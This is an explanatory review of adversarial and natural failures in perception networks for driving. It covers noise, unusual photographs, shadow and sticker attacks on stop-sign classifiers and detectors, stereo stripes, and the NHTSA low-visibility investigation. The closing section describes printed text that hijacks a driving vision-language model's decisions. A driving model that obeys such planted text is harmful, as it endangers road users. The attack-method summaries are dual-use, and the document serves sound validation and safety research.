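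A typical noise vector has a length of about σ√n, or 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39, which is 167 times the distance to the nearest error, yet it causes a mistake only once in a hundred tries. This is because an image crosses a flat boundary by moving far enough at right angles to it, and movement in the other 150,527 directions has no effect. Noise spreads its length over all directions, so its component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of 0.1. The boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, and a normally distributed number exceeds that 1% of the time.

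If the noise is scaled down to a length of 0.23, the same as the attacker's change, its component in the harmful direction has a standard deviation of 0.0006. The boundary is then 388 standard deviations away, and no feasible amount of random testing would find the error. Even at σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels per value, the boundary is 23 standard deviations away. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived this gap between noise and attacks for linear classifiers, where it grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

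Sensor noise also changes from one frame to the next, and a tracker can bridge one or two missed frames. If noise alone made a detector miss a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the misses were independent, three misses in a row would occur about once in nine hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second.

### Where the flat boundary fails

To see whether real networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues took test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they estimated the noise level at which the network's error rate was 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's predictions. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close to the images as the networks' error rates in noise would lead us to expect, so a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them.

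One of the paper's illustrations shows the limits of the formula. In noise with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, a fair match for the 0.189 found by a targeted attack. But an untargeted attack made the classifier label the photograph as an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the classifier would label 38% of the noisy copies as indris. Unless it really failed that often, the boundary must bend away from the panda.

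Adversarial training can also break the relationship. On CIFAR-10, it moved errors further away than the formula predicts. On MNIST, an adversarially trained classifier withstood small changes but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary one (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for error sets of any shape, but only for images that are already noisy. If a network misreads 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem does not cover clean images, such as a sign in daylight, so for those the link between the error rate and nearby errors rests on the measurements.

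Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared noise with attacks on images of German traffic signs. They trained small networks to tell pairs of sign classes apart and attacked each image. For the median pair, they found adversarial examples for 77% of the test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images.

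| Largest random change, relative to the adversarial one | Share of attackable sign images that any of the 2,000 changes fooled |
|---|---|
| Twice as long | 0.36% |
| Five times as long | 5.1% |
| Ten times as long | 36% |

These figures are small for the shorter changes, but they are higher than a flat boundary would produce. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, random changes of up to ten times that distance should have fooled the network on about 0.02% of the sign images, which had 2,700 values each. They fooled it on 36%. Either the attack often missed the nearest error, so the real distance was shorter, or the boundary curves around the image, so random changes can cross it in more directions.

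An engineer could test a classifier on thousands of slightly noisy copies of each sign and see almost no failures, yet an attacker could still fool it on most signs. If nobody attacks the car, the low failure rate is reassuring, because ordinary sensor noise will almost never cause the errors that an attack finds. But this kind of noise changes each pixel independently, while most changes in a street scene affect many pixels together.

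### Unaltered photographs that fool networks

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for classification mistakes on unaltered photographs. They collected 7,500 such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. It covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion between them is egregious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle rather than one breed of terrier for a similar one.

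They built the set in four steps:

1. Download photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, using labels and tags that users had supplied.
2. Show ten crops of each photograph to two ResNet-50 classifiers. Discard the photograph if they get any crop right, or if either gives the correct class a confidence above 15%.
3. Keep at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx.
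4. Choose clear photographs of a single class by hand.

For dragonflies, the researchers began with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the classifiers left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452. They chose 80 of these and say they could have chosen hundreds more.

DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90% on ImageNet-A. Most of these photographs are therefore natural adversarial inputs. Since photographs that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121, the two networks must share some weaknesses.

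Many of the mistakes suggest that the classifiers relied on unintended features. They associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In consecutive frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted class switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. In a car, such erratic errors would be easier to catch than steady ones, because a tracker can detect that an object's label has changed three times in a second.

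Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds explained much of the difficulty. They replaced the classifiers with object detectors, which used the same networks but located the object first. A detector based on EfficientNet-B7 reached 53.95% accuracy, higher than the best previous classifiers trained on ImageNet. Driving systems mostly use detectors, so the 2% figure for DenseNet-121 probably overstates how much difficulty they have with such scenes.

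Scores have since risen a great deal. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports results for image networks that were trained on billions of captioned pictures and classify a photograph by matching it to the name of a class. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives a figure for CLIP, an older network of this kind.

| Network | Parameters in the image network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
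| SigLIP-B/16 | 0.1 billion | 45.1% | *Perception Encoder* |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.1 billion | 50.1% | *The Geometry of Robustness* |
| PE core B | 0.1 billion | 62.4% | *Perception Encoder* |
| PE core L | 0.3 billion | 89.0% | *Perception Encoder* |
| PE core G | 1.9 billion | 92.6% | *Perception Encoder* |

The largest network does about as well as the graduate students did. However, it may have seen some of the photographs in training, because ImageNet-A has been public since 2019 and its photographs come from websites that a collection of billions of pictures may well include. A car may also need a smaller network, because its computer has to process images from several cameras many times a second. The three smallest networks in the table still get between 38% and 55% of these photographs wrong.

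Progress on unaltered photographs has not made models resistant to attacks. Under attack, CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.1% to 0.00% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusual photographs, and from 68.35% to 0.00% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs also does not guarantee higher accuracy on unusual ones. When *The Geometry of Robustness* trained CLIP further on ImageNet in the standard way, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 81.3%, but accuracy on ImageNet-A dropped to 36.6%.

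More data can make networks rely more on some unintended features. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested how well networks recognise objects that appear without their typical neighbours. It used three generations of DINO, a family of image networks that learn without labels, and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The gap between typical and untypical scenes was 19.3 points for the first generation, 21.5 for the second and 23.9 for the third, which had learned from the most data. Pasting objects into other scenes while training the classifier reduced the third generation's gap to 6.0 points. Engineers could try the same remedy for stop signs that appear without poles.

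### Object detectors on unusual photographs

ImageNet-A tests classifiers, and Lau, Kim and colleagues made a similar set for object detectors in *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021). They took the detector EfficientDet-D7, which had learned 80 kinds of object from a collection called MSCOCO, and ran it on OpenImages, another collection of about 1.9 million labelled photographs. They kept the 43,860 photographs in which the detector was more than 80% confident about a box that matched no labelled object, or about the wrong class for a box that did match one.

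Five annotators then voted on whether the detector was wrong about each photograph and whether the object was easy to recognise. They rejected objects that were blurred or partly hidden, as well as depictions, such as a picture on a billboard. The final set has 7,934 photographs. The detector's mistakes in it include taking a shark for an airplane, a coin for a clock and a car for a motorcycle.

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the right objects and adds fewer false ones.

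| Detector | mAP on MSCOCO | mAP on the natural adversarial set | The same, ignoring boxes on objects outside the 80 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

These results are from 2021, so they don't cover the detectors a manufacturer would choose today. Lau and colleagues conclude that a better score on MSCOCO does not necessarily mean a better score on their set. The set consists of photographs that EfficientDet-D7 got wrong, which puts it at a disadvantage and may explain why it scores slightly lower than the smaller D4.

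The last column weakens the conclusion further, because much of the drop comes from objects that the detectors had never learned. For Faster R-CNN, ignoring these objects removes the drop entirely. A detector with no class for sharks will either report nothing or assign the wrong class. This is a problem on the road, where a car will meet objects outside the detector's classes, but it is a gap in the training data and doesn't show that the detector weighs its features wrongly.

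Lau and colleagues also tried to find out which features misled EfficientDet-D7. Shuffling patches inside the bounding boxes suggested that the detector was overly sensitive to local texture. Replacing the background made little difference, unlike in the work on classifiers. Whether background misleads a network may therefore depend on its task, so engineers cannot assume that a finding about classifiers holds for a pedestrian detector.

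The set leaves out missed objects because Lau and colleagues found that these were common, especially in crowded scenes. This is another important gap for driving, where a missed pedestrian in a crowd is the error that safety engineers fear most.

### Why selected failures do not give a rate

Suppose one classifier fails on one photograph in a hundred and another on one in a million. An engineer could collect 7,500 failures of the first from 750,000 photographs, and 7,500 of the second from 7.5 billion. Each classifier would score 0% on its own set, although the second is ten thousand times as reliable. Accuracy on a set of selected failures depends on how they were selected, so it can't be used to estimate the failure rates in Burton and colleagues' requirements.

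The selection records are better evidence of the error rate, but they are also hard to interpret. Of the dragonfly photographs, 11% got past the two ResNet-50 classifiers, and 0.1% were included in ImageNet-A. The true error rate could lie between these figures or above both. Some of the 11% had wrong labels or showed hardly any dragonfly, which inflates that figure. But the filter removed every photograph with even one correctly classified crop, including some that the classifiers would have got wrong when given the whole picture, which lowers it.

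For the detector, 43,860 of about 1.9 million photographs (2.3%) were candidates, and 7,934 (0.4%) survived the checks. Here, too, the 2.3% includes mistakes in the labels, since OpenImages doesn't mark every object. The 0.4% leaves out missed objects and anything blurred.

Neither collection is a random sample of what a car sees on the road. People upload photographs to Flickr because something in them is worth looking at, while a car's camera records whatever is in front of it, including hours of empty motorway. To estimate how often these errors occur, engineers would have to choose frames from normal driving without looking at the network's answers, then count the errors that a person would not have made. Selected failures show which mistakes are possible, and an engineer can use a few hundred of them to decide what to look for in the much larger random sample.

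### Shadows and projected light

Shadows on road signs are ordinary, and drivers hardly notice them. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used shadows to attack two traffic-sign classifiers, one for US signs and one for German signs. They darkened a triangle on each sign by multiplying its lightness by 0.43, the average ratio they measured in photographs of real shadows. A search algorithm then moved the triangle's corners to lower the classifier's score for the correct sign. This was a black-box attack because the algorithm used only the classifier's scores.

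The search succeeded on 98.23% of the US signs after 91 queries on average, and on 90.47% of the German ones after 127. Weaker shadows succeeded less often, with rates falling to 72.71% and 66.73% when the triangle kept 70% of its lightness.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the attack outdoors, using a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a US "speed limit 25" sign. As a camera moved towards the sign, the classifier misread it in all 220 frames, labelling it "speed limit 35" in 95.91% of them. The researchers had drawn the box around the sign by hand in each frame, so the test covered the classifier but not the detector that would have to find the sign first.

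These shadows succeed because an optimiser chose the position, size and angles of each triangle, so by the definition used here they are adversarial examples, even though they are only shade. We can't estimate how often an accidental shadow would do the same from the average number of queries, because the search concentrates on promising triangles and the average combines easy and hard signs. To find out, researchers would have to record signs under the shadows of real trees, poles and buildings at random times and count the mistakes. They would need to do the same for leaves and splashes of mud.

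Shadows, unlike random noise, can show how long an error would last on the road. Zhong and colleagues simulated the shadow of the cardboard, fixed in place, as the sun moved. The classifier misread a German speed limit sign of 30 as 80 from 8:28:07 to 8:30:06 in the morning, then as 20 until 8:30:52, and was correct before and after. Across the eight signs tested, the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. A car passes a sign in a few seconds, so every car passing during an error would get the same wrong speed limit in frame after frame, and a tracker would find no inconsistency between frames. If an accidental shadow ever has this effect, averaging over frames won't help.

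Zhong and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on signs with randomly placed shadows. The attack then failed on 40.93% of the US signs instead of 1.73%, and on 25.57% of the German signs instead of 9.53%. The original training data evidently contained too few shadows, or too few kinds of them, which is an ordinary functional insufficiency that the attack revealed quickly.

Other researchers have used light instead of shade. Zhong and colleagues describe work by Duan and colleagues, who shone a laser beam in front of an object, and by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, who projected a calculated pattern onto one. Sayles and colleagues lit objects with a lamp that flickers too fast for people to see, which produces stripes in images from cameras that record line by line. These experiments are less relevant to what happens by accident, because sunlight does not form calculated patterns, and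 Zhong and colleagues chose shadows because the laser and the projector look artificial.

### Fog, low contrast and compression

Researchers can also simulate bad conditions without searching for the worst case. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark with 15 kinds of image damage, including fog, blur and low contrast, at five levels of severity. An ImageNet classifier got 75.9% of undamaged photographs right but averaged 45.0% across the kinds of damage they were able to test. It got 51.0% right in the heaviest fog and 9.7% at the lowest contrast.

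No optimiser was involved, so these conditions cause errors by themselves. The errors resemble adversarial ones only if a person can still recognise what the image shows. At the lowest contrast, people may fail too, because the image carries too little information. Telling these cases apart requires testing people on the same damaged images.

If fog acted like an adversarial perturbation, training against such perturbations should help in fog. Ford and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10.

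| Condition, at its most severe | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 76.58% | 44.17% |
| Low contrast | 85.66% | 55.29% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on most kinds of blur and noise. Some conditions therefore resemble adversarial perturbations, but others do not, including fog, which road-vehicle engineers cannot ignore. A network with high robust accuracy may be a worse choice where fog is common.

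Their most striking example is file compression. They trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy pictures and tested it on pictures with the heaviest noise in the benchmark. It classified 57% of them correctly. After JPEG compression, which people can hardly see in such pictures, it classified only 10% correctly. Its label for one picture changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. Here an everyday process had the effect of an attack, although the pictures were already very noisy. In the assurance case of 2017, this belongs under G5, the claim that the function tolerates differences between the training set-up and the car. A manufacturer that trains a network on compressed recordings and then feeds it uncompressed frames introduces such a difference and should test for it.

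### Perception failures in traffic

On the road, nobody filters the images in advance, but investigators seldom know exactly what the network computed. The definition of a natural adversarial input still helps to sort the cases. A case fits the definition if a person would read the recorded image correctly.

| Failure | What a person would make of the recording | Natural adversarial input? |
|---|---|---|
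| A camera network takes a low, yellow moon for an amber traffic light | The moon | Yes |
| A car stops for a stop sign printed on a billboard | An advertisement | Yes, because the error lies in ignoring the context |
| A car brakes for nothing ("phantom braking") | An empty road | Only if the camera network reported a false object. A radar echo or a wrong map entry can have the same effect |
| Glare turns the image white | Nothing | No, this is a sensor limit |
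| The car ahead disappears in fog | Depends on the fog | Only while a person can still make out the car |

*Natural Adversarial Objects* would have excluded the billboard, because its annotators rejected depictions. Drivers have to deal with depictions all the time, on advertisements and the backs of buses, and with real road signs that lorries are carrying to building sites. In such cases the detector recognises the shape correctly but does not determine whether the sign applies.

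The largest current investigation concerns reduced visibility. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a case on Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" after a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The system relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA classes it as driver assistance despite its name. From the start, the case also included three other reports, all about the Model 3.

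NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. The system is supposed to detect when its cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the warning came immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla changed the warning function after the pedestrian's death, but further analysis found that the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

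In the latest reported step, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the US site Electrek. One request is for everything connected with an internal document whose title means roughly "Radar saves us". NHTSA is also reviewing a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. This account is second-hand, and the contents of the document are not public.

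These crashes involve two shortcomings. First, the warning function failed to recognise that the cameras were impaired. This is a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448, with glare or fog as the triggering condition, and it needs no adversarial explanation. Second, according to NHTSA, the system lost track of a lead vehicle in its path or never detected one in each of the crashes reviewed. If the glare had wiped out that part of the image, different feature weights would not have helped. If the vehicle was still faintly visible, the case is closer to that of the pedestrian at night whose outline is only five brightness levels above the background.

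When the network misses a vehicle, investigators could determine whether the camera captured it. They would show the stored frames to people who don't know where the vehicle is and ask them to point to it. If most of them succeed, the camera captured the vehicle, and better training might help the network detect it. If they fail, the remedy has to be another sensor, a lower speed or an earlier warning.

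Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate either. Calculating one would require a complete count of the crashes and the distance these cars drove in poor visibility with the system switched on. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Crash counts also leave out cases where the system missed a car but the driver braked in time.

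## Physical tests on single perception networks

Unlike shadows and fog, which occur naturally, most adversarial examples begin as image files. To affect a car, an adversarial pattern must still work after it is printed and when a camera records it from changing distances and angles. Researchers have disputed since 2016 whether this is possible.

### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They printed altered and unaltered photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, from roughly straight ahead and in normal indoor light. Software cropped each picture to its original frame. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. The last column of the table shows the destruction rate, the share of adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier before printing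 but were classified correctly after being printed and photographed.

| Attack, with a budget of 16 levels out of 255 | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

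The attack that was most effective on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps find subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the adversarial examples from the first two attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% of those from the attacks with many steps.

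"Adversarial examples in the physical world" concludes that an attacker using the fast gradient sign method could expect the classifier to misread about two-thirds of the altered prints. But the classifier also misread a fifth of the unaltered prints, so the attack lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 36.4%.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and a newer phone. This time the attack used the network's answers to the photographs to adapt to the printer and camera. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with budgets between 2 and 16 levels. Even faint changes can therefore fool a network after being photographed if the attacker can optimise for the camera, although a photographed sheet of paper is very different from a sign that a car drives past.

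### "No need to worry"

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a fast object detector, allowing far larger changes than usual. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

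| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved detection at the shorter distance, and none had a clear effect at the longer one. Lu and colleagues conclude that distance destroys the adversarial pattern. However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance of 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further.

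Another of their results shows that greater distance doesn't always help the network. They also altered signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, and these patterns were coarser. Detection of signs altered with the fast gradient sign method fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres, while detection of unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. Lu and colleagues accept that each pattern works best at a particular distance, but argue that a car would still recognise the sign from other distances.

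They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest. But the camera recorded only two frames a second, and a car at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres between frames, so each approach provided few views.

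Lu and colleagues conclude that a majority vote over frames would protect a car from existing attacks. They leave open whether a pattern could work from most viewpoints, because none of the attacks they tested was designed to do so.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Athalye and colleagues answered that question for classifiers, first with printed images and later in 2017 with their 3D-printed turtle. In concurrent work, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked full-sized road signs (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They optimised their patterns over real photographs of signs as well as simulated views, because simulation can miss physical effects. They also accounted for which colours a printer can reproduce.

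Their best-known example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. They attacked two classifiers, one trained on 17 kinds of US signs and one on German signs with US stop signs added. They photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60°. They then filmed it from a car approaching from about 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame.

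| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Intended wrong label | Success from 15 positions | Success from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped as words | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

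Both classifiers recognised the unaltered sign in the corresponding tests, so the errors came from the alterations. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 1.5 metres and 45°, the US classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31, so a slightly different sticker or camera might have reversed the result.

Eykholt and colleagues used a preliminary attack to find where the classifier was most sensitive, and placed their stickers there. They describe strong and weak physical features of a sign, which is close to Burton and colleagues' idea of relevance. A driver identifies a stop sign by its shape, colour and word, and the stickers left all three recognisable. The classifier evidently gave these cues too little weight compared with a few rectangular stickers. But this doesn't show which cues it relied on for unaltered signs.

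The tests also made the attacker's task easier, because the researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the attack produced the intended label in an average of 70% of cases for the US classifier and 60% for the German one. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

### Detectors recognise the stickered signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of these signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs tested, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers give no frame counts and say the effects are too strong for significance tests to be worthwhile.

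Lu and colleagues argue that nobody needs a classifier for neatly cropped road signs, because a car first has to find the sign. They give several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool:

- Careful cropping and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle, but a detector's boxes are often off-centre, so the pattern appears in a different place each time.
- The attacked classifiers saw the sign at 32 × 32 pixels, while each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 × 64, so an attacker may have to change more pixels.
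- A detector also sees the surroundings of the sign.

These reasons are sensible, but Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the stickers for two small classifiers. The experiment therefore shows that the attack did not transfer to these detectors, not how they would perform against an attack designed for them. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that detectors might be vulnerable and said only that nobody had yet demonstrated it.

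Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by the same researchers (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), described patterns that fool both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects. The patterns needed large changes to the sign.

### Attacks designed for detectors

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapted the group's method to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2. The researchers penalised the highest stop-sign score in any box. Their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved within the image, so they also moved and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. They filmed each sign starting from 9 metres away and continuing until it left the picture, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred.

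| Detector and setting | Poster: frames in which the detector missed the sign | Stickers: frames in which the detector missed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

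The attack was clearly weaker outdoors, especially on the detector it was not designed for. The paper gives no matching counts for an unaltered sign, so the attack may not have caused some of the misses. Faster R-CNN also reported only objects with a confidence of at least 80%, which makes a sign easier to hide.

The short range of these recordings matters more for safety. A car needs about 12 metres to brake from 50 km/h, so at that speed it should have detected the sign before the recordings began.

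Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, used a longer approach and a better control. They attacked Faster R-CNN with printed signs, altering only the red area and leaving the white lettering unchanged. In a car park, they placed each altered sign next to a real one and drove towards the pair from about 61 metres at 8 to 24 km/h, recording 24 frames a second. The detector found the real sign in every frame.

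| Intended wrong label | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector recognised the altered signs as stop signs in one of 1,217 frames. The shortest video lasted about 15 seconds, so the majority vote that Lu and colleagues recommended in 2017 would have failed.

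But the patterns were specific to one network. Chen and colleagues tested photographs of their signs, taken from 15 positions, on seven other detectors. Six detected the untargeted sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh detected it in 12. The "person" sign transferred better, and three detectors detected it in at most 4 of the 15. Keeping a network secret therefore gives a manufacturer some protection, but the manufacturer can't rely on it.

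Later work extended the range and improved transfer. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested hiding and appearing attacks on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN from 1 to 25 metres and at angles of up to 60° to either side. They report success rates of up to 92.4%, and outdoors of over 60% for YOLO v3 and over 78% for Faster R-CNN. On detectors they had not designed the patterns for, the rate reached 72% outdoors. They introduced three improvements:

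- The hiding attack disturbs the activations of earlier layers as well as the final output.
- The optimisation shows the object against backgrounds where it usually appears, because detectors also learn from the background.
- The appearing attack combines two patterns, one for long distances and one for short distances.

The second improvement suggests that detectors rely partly on a sign's surroundings, as does an incidental result from the first paper by Lu and colleagues. YOLO detected 30% of the stop signs in their original street photographs but only 11% after they cropped out the surroundings. Cropping also makes the sign fill the image, though, so this comparison can't separate the effect of background from that of size.

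In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) blurred the simulated views to imitate a shaking camera and changed their resolution to imitate a distant sign. They attacked YOLO v5 and recorded more than 1,000 outdoor video clips, with over 100,000 frames, from 1 to 30 metres away, in sun, under cloud and at night. The attacks hid signs from the detector, created false ones and made it confuse one sign with another. They report that the attacks worked under these conditions and transferred to other detectors.

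Distant signs remained difficult because the optimisation often failed when the sign was small in the image. Jia and colleagues therefore made the sign between a tenth and half as wide as the image in 80% of their training examples. For a camera with a 90° field of view, a sign 76 cm wide spans a tenth of the image's width at 3.8 metres. Most of the optimisation therefore used views that a moving car would get only when it was too close to stop.

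### Visible patterns and false signs

The patterns that still work on the road are usually easy to see. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a physical attack on a detector needs large changes so that the camera can capture them, and these stand out on a sign with a plain design. Chen and colleagues tested bold and fainter patterns at 15 positions. The bold patterns prevented a correct detection 73–93% of the time, and the fainter ones 13–53%.

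*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that an attacker has little reason to use such stickers, since covering the sign with a bag or pushing it over would work. It adds that signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack signs they should have, so a car must cope with missing signs anyway. It also questions whether designers should want a network that resists tiny changes if it is worse at recognising ordinary signs.

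This is a good argument against treating sticker attacks as a major security threat, but it is less persuasive about validation. A bag over a sign removes the information, while a stickered sign still shows everything a driver needs, so a network that misses it has used the information badly. Engineers can learn from that failure even if no one ever attacks a sign this way.

An appearing attack, which makes a network detect a sign that isn't there, is harder to replace with covering a sign with a bag or pushing it over, although an attacker could put up a real sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered advertisements and logos so that a network classified them as traffic signs, with success rates above 95% in digital and physical tests, including drive-by tests. More recently, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) based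 its attack on a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions.

A generated picture can look like ordinary advertising or street art, but it can also resemble a real stop sign. If people also read it as a stop sign, it is a fake sign rather than an adversarial example. Success rates for such attacks are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also ask people what they see.

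### Stripes and stereo cameras

Misreading a sign is a mistake about what an object is, but an attack can also cause a mistake about where it is. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida reported that striped patterns can mislead stereo depth estimation, which calculates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. The system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

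Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object at 20 metres shifts by 15 pixels.

This method is known to struggle with repeating patterns. If stripes on an object 20 metres away repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 10 and 20 pixels match about as well as the correct shift of 15. A shift of 10 pixels would place the object at 30 metres, and the car may brake too late. A shift of 20 would place it at 15 metres, and the car may brake unnecessarily.

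This ambiguity is in the images, so it would affect a conventional matching program as well as a neural network. An engineer could run both on the same pair of images to find out whether a striped pattern exploits learned features. If only the network fails, its training is a likely cause. If both fail, the engineer should look first at the measurement, and a radar or lidar reading may help more than retraining.

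### Printed text that the model obeys

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and can express a driving decision in words. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues attacked such models with printed text placed in view of the camera. The text changed the decision of the driving model DriveLM in 81.8% of tests.

Whether this is an adversarial example depends on the model's task. The model may have read the words perfectly, which is all that word recognition requires. But if it has to decide what the car should do, it made a mistake that most drivers would avoid, because they would see that an instruction on a piece of paper has no authority over traffic. The case then fits the definition used here, since someone deliberately altered the scene and a person would still interpret it correctly.

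This failure still differs from the one with the stickered stop sign, where the network detected something that wasn't there. Here the model followed an instruction that was present but that it should have ignored. The closest ordinary case is a stop sign on a billboard.

Researchers could help tell the two kinds apart by expressing the same instruction in different words, fonts and colours, then replacing it with meaningless text of similar appearance. If the effect follows the meaning, the model is following an instruction. If it depends on particular letter shapes or colours, the text is acting more like an adversarial patch. An attack could also combine the two by searching for the wording and appearance that work best.

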